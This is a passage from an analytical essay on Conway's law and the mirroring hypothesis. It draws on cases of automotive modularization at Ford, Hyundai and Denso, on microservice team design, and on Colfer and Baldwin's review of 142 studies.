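The instrument panel fails that test badly. It contains parts of the systems for steering, climate control, entertainment, driver information and safety. Most of these systems also need parts elsewhere, such as in the body, electrical system, transmission or cooling system. Noise and vibration are harder still, because they arise from the whole car and engineers cannot fully assess them until it is complete.

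Whether a boundary is functional therefore depends on the task. The edge of the instrument panel is a functional boundary for assembly, because a worker can install the panel in one step without knowing what is inside. It is not one for design, because it cuts through at least five systems, but carmakers went on to divide the design work there too.

Suppliers' commercial history also shaped module boundaries. Just Auto's trade-press article *Defining modules* reports that component makers competing to lead particular product areas defined modules within boundaries already familiar in their industry. It also describes a General Motors plant in Antwerp where a logistics company assembled complete bumper units, although another company had led their design.

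By the late 1990s, car executives wanted suppliers to design modules as well as build them. Their example was the personal computer, whose parts come from specialized firms that work separately and follow industry-wide interfaces. Carmakers hoped this strategy, which Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) call "Modularity+Outsourcing", would let them shed factories and other assets and invest more in services for their customers. But they had no shared interfaces, and even within one company, the parts included in a module usually differed from one car model to the next. According to Jacobides and colleagues, the strategy failed to bring the expected benefits and risked giving suppliers control over the carmakers' future.

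### Ford's nineteen modules

Ford went further than most. Between 1999 and 2001, MacDuffie and other researchers interviewed people at its headquarters, on one of its vehicle projects and at Visteon, a supplier that had been Ford's parts division until 1999. A Ford task force had divided the entire vehicle into 19 modules, using the assembly-line definition of a module. Ford's chief executive wanted suppliers to take on more of the investment, risk and expertise. One engineer thought Ford should give suppliers a target price and let them work out how to meet it.

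Visteon responded with a new instrument panel. In the usual design, each component had its own housing and microprocessor, and bulky wiring connected them. Visteon's engineers put everything into one casing, combined the electronics on a few circuit boards and replaced the wiring with flat ribbons. They hinged the top half so mechanics could open it and change the boards. They claimed to have cut the weight by 44%, the number of components by 30% and the cost by 20%.

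The engineer who evaluated the panel for Ford called it a great concept and thought its huge glove box would have sold the car. But the ribbon wiring did not meet Ford's requirements for temperature or vibration, and vibration also affected the circuit boards, which stood on their edges. The windscreen kept the hinged top from opening properly. The panel passed Ford's initial tests but failed all those under extreme conditions.

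The windscreen is the simplest example of the problem. It was outside Visteon's module, so an engineer could improve everything inside the panel and still produce a feature that did not work in a car. One early conversation with the people who knew the car's body would probably have prevented this. But Visteon's engineers resented the Ford engineers who checked their work, and both companies expected modules to reduce the need for contact. MacDuffie thinks earlier and more frequent discussion might have solved some of the problems before Visteon finished the design.

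Hidden dependencies were only one reason the other modules failed. Ford's purchasing staff could not find a supplier able to design and build a complete inner door. A front-end module would have saved 20 pounds, but workers could not fit it in one step because of the assembly plant's layout. The chief engineer had set out to use all 19 modules but used none.

Ford disbanded the task force in 2001. By then, a senior manufacturing executive had admitted that neither Ford nor its suppliers really understood how the electronics in an instrument panel had to work with the rest of the car's electrical system. Ford had modularized prematurely, fixing the borders between modules and beginning to divide the design work along them before its engineers knew how the modules depended on one another.

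Other factors helped to end the programme. Accidents involving Ford's Explorer and its Firestone tyres led to a crisis in 2000 and 2001, and the chief executive who had championed modules left in October 2001. A project's chief engineer also had little to gain from risking a new module, since he would have to pay for extra engineers to check it and might get no credit if it worked. Even modules with well-chosen boundaries could have failed under these conditions.

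### Hyundai and Mobis

Hyundai started with only three of the same assembly-line modules at about the same time: the chassis, the instrument panel and the front end. It bought them from Mobis, a separate company that it had formed in 2000 from its own parts businesses and those of Kia, a carmaker it had taken over. Hyundai's first aim was to cut production costs. Wages at one Mobis plant in Korea were about two-thirds of those at the Hyundai factory it supplied.

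At first, Mobis only assembled parts. To earn more, it had to improve the design of its modules, so it expanded its research staff from 150 engineers in 1999 to 700 in 2007. Between 30% and 40% of its engineers came from Hyundai and knew how whole cars worked, while the others came from component makers. To develop shared electronic controls for the chassis, Mobis put its software and hardware engineers in one office and got data on the body and engine from Hyundai and Kia. When a car had noise or vibration problems, engineers from Hyundai and Mobis met frequently to fix them.

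Contact between the two companies thus increased after Hyundai separated them. Ford had expected modules to do the opposite, but more contact suited parts with so many dependencies across their borders. Like the engine makers that kept experts on components they bought, Hyundai and Mobis each needed knowledge beyond their own share of the work.

MacDuffie reports slow but steady progress in design at Mobis, and Hyundai kept its modules while Ford gave up most of its plans. This is only limited evidence for Hyundai's approach, because MacDuffie chose the two firms for their contrast and gives no measurements for comparing their designs. Mobis also had a fast-growing carmaker as a guaranteed customer, and its profitable trade in spare parts paid for research. It was Hyundai Motor's largest shareholder as well. This money and security may have helped Mobis succeed as much as its engineers' communication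 with Hyundai's did.

Its success was also hard to repeat elsewhere. By the time of MacDuffie's account, Mobis had only one customer outside the Hyundai group, Chrysler, and a manager said it was very difficult to get the necessary information from other carmakers. Toyota and Honda showed little interest in modules because they believed that they already got the benefits of working closely with suppliers and that modules might harm quality.

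### Modularity and modularization

MacDuffie uses the contrast to separate modularity from modularization, which people often confuse. Modularity is a property of a design, while modularization is the process in which engineers learn what the dependencies are, decide where to put the borders and adjust the interfaces. A company can announce a list of modules quickly, but making the design modular may take years of learning and may not be possible for every product.

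This learning usually requires a lot of contact across the proposed boundary. If managers cut that contact because they assume the parts are already separate, they lose the means of checking that assumption. Ford treated the remaining dependencies as evidence that it and its suppliers lacked skill. Hyundai's engineers expected such dependencies and had a routine for dealing with them.

Modularization does not necessarily make a product more modular. As Mobis reduced the number of parts in its modules, each part took on more functions, so the parts within a module became more tightly connected, while noise and vibration still crossed module boundaries. A firm can learn from modularizing that a boundary is in the wrong place, or that it should not divide the work there.

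MacDuffie interprets Hyundai's arrangement as mirroring because the companies worked separately on production, which was easy to divide by module, and together on design, which was hard to divide. The interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a researcher who can choose between production and design after seeing the organization will often find that one of them matches. A fair test has to specify in advance which task's dependencies it will compare with which organizational ties.

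The order of events at Hyundai also supports Conway more than Thompson. Hyundai reorganized after the 1997 Asian financial crisis, and its closely linked companies then made gradual design changes possible. But those changes stayed within module boundaries that came from the assembly line, so the reorganization affected what happened inside the modules more than where their boundaries were.

### One supplier and two carmakers

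If physics alone determined a component's boundaries, two carmakers buying similar components from the same supplier should define those boundaries in much the same way. Cabigiosu, Camuffo and Zirpoli compared two such projects, both started in 2003, in *Modularity, interfaces definition and the integration of external sources of innovation*. Denso Thermal Systems developed air-conditioning systems for two European carmakers, called Alpha and Beta in the study. The systems used similar technology and were for competing light commercial vehicles. The researchers chose air conditioning because it is one of the easiest parts of a car to separate from the rest.

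With the help of Denso's project leaders, they listed every interface between the air conditioning and other parts of the vehicle. An interface could involve space, energy, material or information. For each one, they recorded whether it followed a standard and scored its stability during the project from 1 (often changed) to 5 (fixed from the start).

| | Alpha | Beta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interfaces | 18 | 23 |
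| Followed an industry or company standard | 10 | 20 |
| Fixed from the start (score of 5) | 18 | 9 |
| Score of 3 or less | 0 | 12 |

Alpha was able to fix everything in advance because its own engineers understood air conditioning, which the company considered a distinctive feature of its vehicles. It even specified some components inside Denso's system. Beta knew less about the technology and began with hypotheses, which it revised with Denso and its other suppliers as they worked. Both projects met their targets for time, cost and quality.

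Cabigiosu and colleagues conclude that a carmaker's knowledge and strategy, rather than the technology, determine the interfaces. They also say Alpha relied more on standard interfaces, but they count 87% of Beta's interfaces as standard and only 56% of Alpha's. The real difference between the companies was how early they fixed the interfaces. Even a standard interface can change during a project if the engineers switch to another standard.

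The individual scores suggest that physics did constrain the interfaces involving fluids and heat, while those where the air conditioning had to fit around the interior were open to negotiation. Beta's interfaces with the engine cooling system and the refrigerant circuit were almost as stable as Alpha's, all scoring 4 or 5. Ten of Beta's 12 unstable interfaces were with the instrument panel or the crossbar. One of Denso's managers explained that whenever the supplier changed the cockpit's style, the air conditioning had to change too.

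Stable interfaces did not reduce the need to communicate. Alpha's specifications left some dependencies unresolved, so Denso rented space near Alpha and stationed two engineers there, with daily contact at first. Beta used monthly meetings, inspectors and a five-step procedure with detailed milestones. Based on Alpha's interfaces alone, the mirroring hypothesis would have predicted far less communication than there was.

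Denso's managers also mentioned a third carmaker, Gamma, which tried to fix all the interfaces in advance, as Alpha did, but lacked Alpha's knowledge. The interfaces had to change when unexpected conflicts appeared. Denso did a lot of redesign, and the project was late and over budget. This appears to be another case of premature modularization, in one of the most separable parts of a car, though the account comes only from the supplier.

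The study is based entirely on 12 interviews at Denso, and the researchers did not speak to the carmakers. Beta's system was also based on an earlier one from a competitor of Denso's, which may be another reason its interfaces kept changing. The two projects show that the technology allowed different boundaries, but they cannot show how much of the difference came from the carmakers' knowledge.

### Displays for notebook computers

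A part that is easy to separate will not necessarily be made by another firm. Modularity might loosen an organization in two ways. A firm might switch more freely between suppliers, or it might stop making the part and buy it from outside. Much of the literature treats both as natural results of a modular product, but statistical tests were slow to come, as the Organizations and Markets blog post *Empirical Work on Modularity* (2006) observed.

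The post praised one such test, Hoetker's *Do Modular Products Lead to Modular Organizations?*, which studied flat-panel displays for notebook computers. Hoetker found support for only part of the assumed relationship, because modularity did not affect the choice of supplier in the same way as the decision to outsource.

This matters for studies that measure organizational ties by common employer. A notebook maker may keep producing a separable display because it already owns the factory, and a carmaker may buy an inseparable instrument panel because the supplier pays lower wages. By that measure, the notebook maker has a tie that the design doesn't require, and the carmaker has no tie to its supplier even though the design has dozens of dependencies across that boundary.

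## Microservices and teams arranged to shape them

Microservices are small programs that run separately, call one another over a network, and together do the work of one large application. Developers can release a new version of one without releasing the rest. The alternative is a monolith, a single program that they release as a whole. Of the systems already in wide use, microservices are the most similar to AI services.

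Companies often give each service its own team, so the boundary between two services is also a boundary between two teams. *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (2026) traces the practice to the small "two-pizza teams" that Amazon formed in the early 2000s. *One Microservice per Developer*, by Amoroso d'Aragona, Li and colleagues (2023), cites a developer who thinks companies need microservices more to manage huge numbers of people than to manage huge software.

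### Choosing the architecture before the teams

Managers can try to use Conway's law as well as heed it as a warning. In the inverse Conway manoeuvre, they first choose an architecture, then arrange teams so that the teams' usual communication will produce it. For example, a company that wants a separate payment service creates a payment team and tries to ensure that its members seldom need anyone outside it.

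Software writers usually trace the manoeuvre's name to Simons and Leroy (2010), in *Contending with Creaky Platforms CIO*. Both worked at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. In an extract from their book *Team Topologies* on Bookmate, Matthew Skelton and Manuel Pais instead credit James Lewis, also of Thoughtworks, and others around 2015. That date is too late, because Thoughtworks (2014) had already recommended the manoeuvre as worth a trial.

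*Team Topologies* turned the idea into a scheme with four kinds of team, which *Harmonizing DevOps Taxonomies* (2023) summarizes. A stream-aligned team handles one stream of work from start to finish, and a platform team gives it internal tools such as cloud services. An enabling team helps other teams learn skills they lack. A complicated-subsystem team looks after a part of the system that would overtax the other teams, such as payment.

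The payment team's boundary is based on how much one group can know, not on how few dependencies cross it. A payment service could therefore suit a team of specialists and still depend heavily on the rest of the shop.

### An online shop divided in two ways

Suppose an online shop has three functions: a catalogue, payment and delivery. Each needs an interface that customers see, logic that applies the rules and a database that stores the records, so the shop has nine parts.

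| | Catalogue | Payment | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Interface** | Product pages | Card form | Address form |
| **Logic** | Prices and stock | Charges and refunds | Carriers and delivery costs |
| **Database** | Products | Payments | Parcels |

The company could form a team for each row or each column. Conway's law predicts that the row teams will build one large interface, one large program for the logic and one shared database. It predicts that the column teams will build three services, each with its own pages, rules and records, though customers might see no difference between the two systems.

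In this example the nine parts have eleven dependencies, and the two arrangements put different ones across a border.

| Dependency | Teams for interface, logic and database | Teams for catalogue, payment and delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each function's interface on its logic (3) | Crosses a border | Within a team |
| Each function's logic on its database (3) | Crosses a border | Within a team |
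| Payment logic on catalogue logic, for prices | Within a team | Crosses a border |
| Delivery logic on catalogue logic, for weights | Within a team | Crosses a border |
| Delivery logic on payment logic, for proof of payment | Within a team | Crosses a border |
| Card and address forms on the product pages, for a common layout (2) | Within a team | Crosses a border |
| **Dependencies across a border** | **6** | **5** |

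The arrangements have almost the same number of dependencies, so the choice between them depends on which dependencies the company's changes will involve. Letting customers pick a delivery day, for example, requires a new field on the form, a rule about which days are possible and a place to store the answer. That takes all three row teams but only one column team. Changing the look of every page takes one row team and all three column teams.

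Thoughtworks' *Applying Conway's Law to improve your software development* (2017) recommends column teams because the business changes constantly and one team can carry out each change from start to finish. This is plausible for a shop, but the article gives no data on how often each kind of change occurs. Some changes also involve more than one column. Selling in several currencies, for example, would affect the catalogue, the charges and probably the delivery costs.

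*Fast and Efficient What-If Analyses of Invocation Overhead and Transactional Boundaries* (2025), which draws on an industrial case, points out that developers can rewrite the inside of one service fairly easily, but moving a boundary means changing several services in step. It looks for two signs of a bad boundary: too much time lost in calls between services, and a transaction (a set of changes that must all succeed or all fail) split between services. In the shop, the payment service might charge a customer's card just before the delivery service fails to book the parcel. In a monolith with one database, the programmer can usually have the database cancel both steps.

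### Who works on which service

If companies and communities build one service per team, the record of who changed which service should show it. Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues looked for this pattern in 38 open-source projects with 379 services. They had no list of teams, so they checked whether each developer worked on only one service.

Hardly any project followed that rule. In 16 projects, one person had worked on every service, and in another 10, several people had. In the remaining 12, nobody had worked on every service, but some developers had worked on more than one. These groups include all 38 projects, but the paper also states that two projects always followed the rule.

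The researchers then counted how often each developer went back to a service after working on a different one, to check whether people were working on several services at once or had moved from one to another. The median was zero in 53% of the projects, between 1 and 10 in 34%, and above 10 in 13%. So in about half of the projects, at least half of the developers never went back. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that in most cases developers work on several services in parallel. A small group in each project evidently does, while many others contribute to one service and leave.

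The test is also stricter than Conway's law. One team can own two services, as Conway expected, and a member who works on both breaks the rule for developers but not the one for teams. More importantly, a shared developer is an organizational tie, so if the payment and delivery services depend on each other, mirroring predicts that some people will work on both. Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues did not record which services depended on which, so their result counts against a popular piece of management advice more than against the mirroring hypothesis.

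They suggest that volunteers choose their own tasks, and they state that no company directly sponsors any of the projects. But one of their examples, a project in which eight people had worked on all 18 services, belongs to a company, SourceFuse.

Li, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Organizational Decoupling in Microservices Through Key Developer Allocation*, studied that project in more detail. They had records of 1,331 commits (saved sets of changes) by 61 contributors between May 2020 and November 2024, when the project had 16 services. They measured the organizational coupling between two services, which is high when the same people do a lot of work on both and keep switching between them. For one developer and two services, it is

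*Coupling = 2ab / (a + b) × k / 2(n − 1)*

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of code the developer changed in each service, *n* is the number of commits to either, and *k* is the number of switches from one to the other.

Suppose a developer changes 300 lines of the payment service and 100 of the delivery service in five commits. The first factor is 2 × 300 × 100 / 400, or 150. If she commits in the order payment, delivery, payment, payment, delivery, she switches three times, so the second factor is 3/8 and the coupling is about 56. If she finishes all three payment commits before starting on delivery, she switches once and the coupling is about 19.

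Li and colleagues found that "key developers", people with wide or rare knowledge of the code or many links to others, accounted for 97.68% of the coupling. A high share is partly expected, because the measured coupling rises with the amount of code a person changes, and key developers change the most.

The figures for the individual key developers add up to roughly 32,000 in the first year, 70,000 in the second, 12,000 in the third and 1,200 in the fourth, although the number of commits was similar each year. By then the ties between services had almost disappeared. If organization shapes design, the dependencies between the services should also have decreased, or at least stopped growing. Li and colleagues suspect that organizational coupling degrades an architecture, but they did not test it.

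*Analyzing the Evolution of Structural Communities within Microservice Architecture* (2026) examines whether services that depend on one another form clusters around business processes. It treats a service that belongs to several clusters as a possible sign of a badly placed boundary. Researchers could properly test mirroring in microservices by comparing such clusters with the record of who wrote each service.

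### Modular networks and modular code

*A Quantitative Study on Conway's Law in Technical Architectures* (Grewe, 2025) relates collaboration between developers to the structure of their code, though for software architectures in general rather than microservices specifically. Grewe's collaboration network links two developers if both recently changed the same code. The network is modular if it divides into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Grewe associates a good, modular architecture with low complexity and small units of code.

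Using regression models, Grewe found a strong link between modular networks and modular architectures. Architectures tended to be worse where expertise was too concentrated. The concentration may be a cause or a result of the poor architecture, as with Gnumeric, the open-source spreadsheet written mostly by a few people.

Both sides of the comparison in the main result come from the code. If a program already consists of separate modules, people who work on different modules will rarely change the same code, so the network will look modular even if they talk every day. Grewe's finding is good evidence that the two patterns coincide, but not that the people shaped the code.

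An organization's age can also produce such a correlation. In *Organisational Structure Patterns in Agile Teams*, Tamburri, Kazman and Fahimi (2020) studied 30 software organizations in nine large companies, all of which had recently adopted agile methods (short cycles of work by largely self-organizing teams). The most common arrangement, informal networks of close-knit groups that share a workplace, occurred in over 37% of the organizations and was associated with the highest number of reported architecture problems. But it appeared only in organizations up to a year old. New organizations may have more problems because their software is unfinished, regardless of how they are arranged.

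### Two sites and their interface specifications

Separate teams are supposed to need little contact because a specification tells each of them how to call the other's service. *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code* (Herbsleb and Grinter, 1999) studied a Lucent department that relied on this while developing a telecommunications product at a site in Germany and a new site in the UK. The department had divided the architecture so that each component belonged to only one site. In 18 interviews, managers and developers described how they had tried to put the parts together.

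The specifications showed the order in which components would send each other messages, but often left out the types of message, what a component should return and how fast it had to respond. Each group filled the gaps with its own assumptions, then tested its code against simulators it had written of the other group's components. The simulators contained the same assumptions as the code, so the tests passed and the groups discovered the conflicts only during integration. A microservice team that tests against its own imitation of a neighbouring service runs the same risk.

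Some developers noticed the gaps and settled them through informal agreements, which they rarely wrote down. One developer had agreed with another group that its component would check all data before sending it to his. The testers did not know this, so they sent his component bad data and filed a series of bug reports.

Many useful conversations started without a purpose. Two colleagues chatting at one site discovered that they disagreed about which circuit board would hold a particular chip, and resolved it in minutes. Such conversations did not happen between the sites. One developer estimated that people at a single site could settle the questions about a small change within an hour, while people at two sites would need a day for a trivial change and several days for anything larger.

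The delays also affected the code. Some developers made the smallest change they could, regardless of which change would have been best, because they feared that if they broke the system, it would be hard to repair across two sites. This is one of the few places in the literature where developers describe from their own experience how difficulty communicating changed their design, which is the mechanism behind Conway's law.

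About half a dozen British developers eventually went to Germany, often for months, and problems became much quicker to solve. Herbsleb and Grinter still recommend assigning separate components to separate sites, but only for well-understood products whose interfaces are likely to stay stable. In their companion article, *Architectures, coordination, and distance* (1999), they call modular design "necessary, but not sufficient". Their evidence comes from one difficult project with a new site, two languages and a tight schedule. They studied integration because the first interviewees had named it as a source of trouble, so the study shows how specifications fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

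### Does rearranging the teams change the architecture?

All these studies observed teams and software without changing them. The inverse Conway manoeuvre needs stronger evidence, because it assumes that managers can change an architecture by rearranging teams. The evidence for that is mostly practitioners' testimony.

Two small studies of new designs come closest to an experiment. In *Impact of Communication Structure on System Design*, Blatter, Gledhill and colleagues (2013) gave small teams fixed communication channels and asked them to design a system. No team with restricted channels reached the ideal architecture, but all their designs were closer to the ideal than to the team's own structure. According to *Empirical study of communication structures and barriers in geographically distributed teams* (Bano, Zowghi and Sarkissian, 2016), the unrestricted control group produced a complete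 system, while the others had particular gaps. Restricting communication may therefore have damaged the designs without making them mirror the organization. Blatter and colleagues call their pilot inconclusive.

*Relationships Between Communication Structure and Software Architecture* (De Santana, Da Silva and colleagues, 2013) compared two industrial teams. One met daily and talked often, while the other worked under a command hierarchy and its members communicated very little. The first team's design was simpler but more tightly coupled, which fits the comparison of firms with open-source communities. The hierarchical team worked more efficiently, which surprised the researchers. Because the study covered only two teams, any difference in skill or leadership could explain either result.

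Practitioners' accounts deal with existing systems, where the manoeuvre is harder. In a comment on Kelly's *Empirical research supports Conway's Law* (2009), Skelton recalled a talk about how Vodafone and HP had reorganized teams to get the architecture they wanted. This secondhand account includes no measurements of the software before or after the reorganizations.

t2informatik's *Conway’s one-way street* describes a company that arranged its teams sensibly in order to break up a monolith. Months later, the teams still could not work independently. They succeeded only after the company changed their goals and put a lot of effort into the architecture itself. The monolith is now gone and development is much faster, but it is impossible to say how much of this the reorganization achieved. The redesign of Mozilla, which came before any large outside community had formed around it, suggests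 that deliberate work on the code can be enough.

In *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs*, the software consultant Verraes (2022) thinks such cases are typical. He argues that a design follows the organization only as far as the design is flexible, and quotes a client's technology chief: "We reorganised, but the system didn't get the memo." One of his clients had built its product from a form builder and a rule engine so that domain experts could add features without programmers. A few years later, anything those tools could not handle required engineers, budgets and shortcuts, and Verraes judged that reorganizing the teams would not have helped. Conway told Verraes that he sees the relationship between communication and design "as a constraint and no more".

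Supporters of the manoeuvre can accept much of this. IT Revolution's *Conway's Law Critical for Efficient Team Design in Tech*, which presents the ideas of *Team Topologies*, says only that reshaping an organization makes the desired design more likely, with "no guarantee". But supporting that claim requires counting failures as well as successes, and companies have little reason to give talks about reorganizations that changed nothing.

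The research literature has a similar gap. Betz and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed checked whether people and software matched, and sometimes how closely, but not how the match changed over time. They conjecture a "rubber band effect", in which a reorganization creates a mismatch and the software's design eventually changes to fit the new organization. If they are right, the boundaries between services could for some years reflect teams that no longer exist.

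Companies already create the conditions for testing this. Ericsson, for example, began a large product in Sweden in 2001, added developers in India in 2004 and had moved all the work there by 2010. Researchers could measure the dependencies in such a product before and after each move, and compare them with those in a similar product whose developers didn't move. If the rubber band effect exists, the first product's dependencies should shift towards the new division of work after each move.

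## What 142 studies show together

Each study described so far covers one product, one industry or at most a few dozen projects. To find out how common mirroring is, Colfer and Baldwin collected 142 studies that had examined both technical dependencies and organizational ties. Their best-known figure, that 70% of studies found mirroring, covers only 50 of the 142.

### How they chose and sorted the studies

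In 2009 they searched 19 journals for articles that combined terms such as "modularity" with terms such as "division of labor". They also searched a large index of computing literature for studies of open collaborative projects, in which people choose their own tasks and share their work freely. They then followed up the references, added studies they already knew, and dropped those without enough data to compare dependencies with ties. This left 103 studies, and a second search in 2015 added 39.

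Software accounts for 39 of the studies, cars for 19 and semiconductors for 15. Few cover services, mining or continuous processes such as oil refining. Searching for "modularity" may also have favoured products that people already thought of as modular.

Colfer and Baldwin divided the studies by research question. The 68 descriptive studies examined whether ties and dependencies occur in the same places. The other 74 examined how well mirrored and unmirrored organizations performed.

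### Where mirroring occurs

| Descriptive studies of | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes in whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Work within firms | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **All industries and firms** | **35 (70%)** | **11 (22%)** | **4 (8%)** | **50** |
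| **Open collaborative projects** | **5 (28%)** | **3 (17%)** | **10 (56%)** | **18** |

The 70% figure is easy to misquote because it excludes the open projects. *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation* (2023), for example, gives it as the result for the descriptive studies in general. With the open projects included, 40 of 68 studies found mirroring, or 59%.

In all seven industry studies, as with IBM's System/360, a more modular design broke up an industry of integrated firms. These findings support Thompson's view.

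The performance studies include three more industry studies, two of which describe the opposite change. After Shimano introduced a bicycle drivetrain whose parts worked closely together, customers stopped buying separate modules and specialist makers left the market. In British construction, specialist firms merged because they could not resolve the dependencies between their parts of a building. The third study fits Conway's law better, because the borders between firms limit which designs anyone can build. The American construction industry consists of specialist firms that match current building practice, and it has been unable to adopt innovations that would require several of them to coordinate.

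### Does mirroring improve performance?

The performance studies of industries and firms produced these counts.

| Arrangement | Performed well | Performed poorly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partly mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Unmirrored | 13 | 10 |

The counts add up to 70, which matches the number of performance studies excluding the four on open projects. But the paper gives a total of 64, and its percentages appear to be based on that figure, so they add up to 109%. The counts are therefore safer to use than the percentages.

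Thirty-one studies support the advice to mirror, because in them mirrored organizations did well or unmirrored ones did badly. Another 19 contradict it, and 20 favour partial mirroring. All ten unmirrored failures were cases of premature modularization, and five of the six mirrored failures were cases of the mirroring trap. All four studies of open projects support mirroring, but they are too few to draw conclusions from.

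Management researchers tend to study successful firms, so these counts are not success rates. Suppose 100 firms try partial mirroring and 60 do well. If researchers visit only firms with a good reputation, every partly mirrored firm in the literature will be a success. The 20 successes and no failures therefore show that many successful firms use partial mirroring, but not how often firms that try it succeed.

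### Counting verdicts

Colfer and Baldwin gave each study a verdict and counted the verdicts. A meta-analysis would instead estimate the strength of the relationship in each study and give the more precise estimates more weight. That would be difficult here because the studies have no common scale. Some measure conversations between engineers, while others measure patents or decisions to outsource a part.

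A count of verdicts gives an interview study of one firm the same weight as a statistical study of hundreds, and it can give a weak correlation the same weight as a strong one. The 70% therefore describes how often researchers found mirroring, not what share of technical dependencies have a matching organizational tie. At Pratt & Whitney, teams discussed 61% of the interfaces between their components, which one reader might call mirroring and another partial mirroring.

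Colfer and Baldwin accept that their classification was subjective and coarser than the studies themselves. Some of the verdicts also come from overlapping research. Baldwin, MacCormack and their collaborators wrote three of the four studies in the sample that found open-source code to be more modular than commercial code.

### Two ways to test open-source projects

Open-source projects seem to both support and contradict the mirroring hypothesis. In the matched pairs, MacCormack and colleagues found that loosely organized communities wrote more modular code than firms did, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of the open projects in the review did not show mirroring. Both results can be true because they come from different tests.

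One test compares the whole organization with the whole system, which is how *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) presents the hypothesis. The other test checks, for each pair of interdependent parts, whether the people responsible for one have a tie to those responsible for the other.

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan work on Tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Tasks 1 and 2 depend on each other, and so do Tasks 3 and 4. Alice talks only to Carol, and Bob only to Dan. The tasks and the people each form two separate pairs, so the two networks are equally modular. The first test would show a perfect match, even though nobody talks to the person whose task is linked to theirs. Liu (2015) warns in *Products and Organizations, Mirrors in a Funhouse* that comparing overall modularity can produce this kind of false support.

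Open-source projects usually pass the first test because their members have few ties and their code is fairly modular, but they often fail the second. In four of the ten unmirrored studies, a few core developers worked on many different modules. In five others, temporary groups worked closely together on the same code. Colfer and Baldwin classify the tenth study as flawed.

Of the five open-source studies that the review counts as mirrored, four found only that the code was modular. Without those four, one of the remaining 14 studies found mirroring, three found partial mirroring and ten found none. So open-source projects fit the hypothesis even less well in the pair-by-pair test than the review's figures suggest.

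Only the pair-by-pair test can show whether a particular boundary in a system is also a boundary between groups. Three studies in the review looked for such matches in software and found none between identifiable groups of developers and particular modules.

### Saving attention

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save attention. Nobody in a complex project can understand every part or talk to everyone, so people mostly talk to those they share problems with. This pattern can develop without planning, as engineers who keep running into the same conflict start calling each other and contacts that serve no purpose lapse.

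Contact is most useful when one person's best choice depends on predicting what another will do. When people fully understand a dependency, they can often replace conversation with a rule or a standard. A common employer may help in a different way, by making people more willing to cooperate.

If this explanation is right, mirroring should weaken when people can coordinate with less effort by other means, or when they expect the benefits to outweigh the extra attention required. The exceptions in the review largely fit that prediction.

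### Relational contracts between firms

Nine of the 13 unmirrored successes involved relational contracts. Firms honor such agreements mainly because they want to keep working together or value trust and reputation, not because a court could force them to.

In a relational contract, each firm has to convince the other that it will act in good faith. Toyota, Honda and Nissan did this partly by investing in their suppliers. They set up programmes to teach their own skills in the suppliers' plants, with clear rules for sharing the financial gains. Apple and the manufacturer SCI agreed to assess together whether each other's innovations were feasible. Apple's promise to buy SCI's parts for three years was enforceable, but other terms were not. Legal scholars who studied the contract think the unenforceable terms were meant to help the firms learn how far to trust each other.

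The firms also need a shared understanding of the product. Chrysler first had a supplier develop the windscreen wipers for its Jeep Cherokee from written specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two firms started again. The second attempt succeeded after their engineers began meeting in person and telephoning every day.

All this takes time and money, so Colfer and Baldwin ask why the firms did not merge instead. In the successful cases, the necessary skills were spread among several firms, and combining them in one would have been slow and expensive. The approach also needs a willing partner. Polaroid tried to work with suppliers on the film and batteries for its SX-70 camera, but the suppliers were unresponsive, so Polaroid made these parts itself.

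Whether relational contracts are exceptions depends on what counts as a tie. Chrysler's engineers and the supplier's talked every day but had different employers, so the project was mirrored if ties are measured by communication and unmirrored if they are measured by employment. At least some of the nine unmirrored successes are therefore evidence that a project can succeed without a common employer, but not that it can succeed without communication.

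### Short-lived groups and shared code

The internet makes it very easy for people to form a group for a few days. In the free-software project GNU, contributors in different places worked together by mailing list and instant message, often in real time. In FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, developers from different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day.

These groups have plenty of ties while they work, so Colfer and Baldwin do not regard them as a real contradiction. But a study that recorded only employers or locations would miss those ties.

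Some people coordinate only through the code, which may be one reason Mauerer and colleagues found so little benefit from communication. Colfer and Baldwin call this stigmergy, a term also used for how social insects respond to what others have left behind. In some programming contests, competitors could read and change each other's entries. One observer described the winning program as the "tangled effort of dozens of people".

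Coordinating through the code saves attention only when a programmer can understand the relevant part quickly, test a change with little effort and undo it if it does harm. The change must also not spread far, and she must be able to make a good choice without knowing what others are about to do. Small contributions often meet these conditions. In the more interdependent parts of a program, people still need to talk, and many open projects have a small group of core contributors who keep in frequent contact and work throughout the system. When the review appeared, no study had tested whether this group works mainly in the technical core.

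This exception is more serious than that of short-lived groups because people can handle a dependency well without any direct tie between them. A lack of communication across a boundary is therefore weak evidence that the boundary follows function.

### Modular design inside a firm

The other four unmirrored successes have the opposite mismatch, with many ties but few dependencies. At Black and Decker, people from several departments worked closely to create a set of standard components for a wide range of power tools. Sony designed the Walkman as a reconfigurable platform, which let it sell many versions at low cost. The third case is Netscape's redesign of Mozilla. In the fourth, a software team isolated a piece of code because a dispute over its licence threatened the rest of the program.

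Colfer and Baldwin argue that such designs do not arise naturally in a firm, because people who work closely together tend to connect their parts. The four firms made an extra effort to prevent this because they expected a benefit, such as product variety or freedom from a legal threat.

The other three cases add to the evidence from Mozilla that a firm's communication habits need not determine the design of its products, though researchers may not have studied firms that tried the same thing and failed.

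### Later reviews

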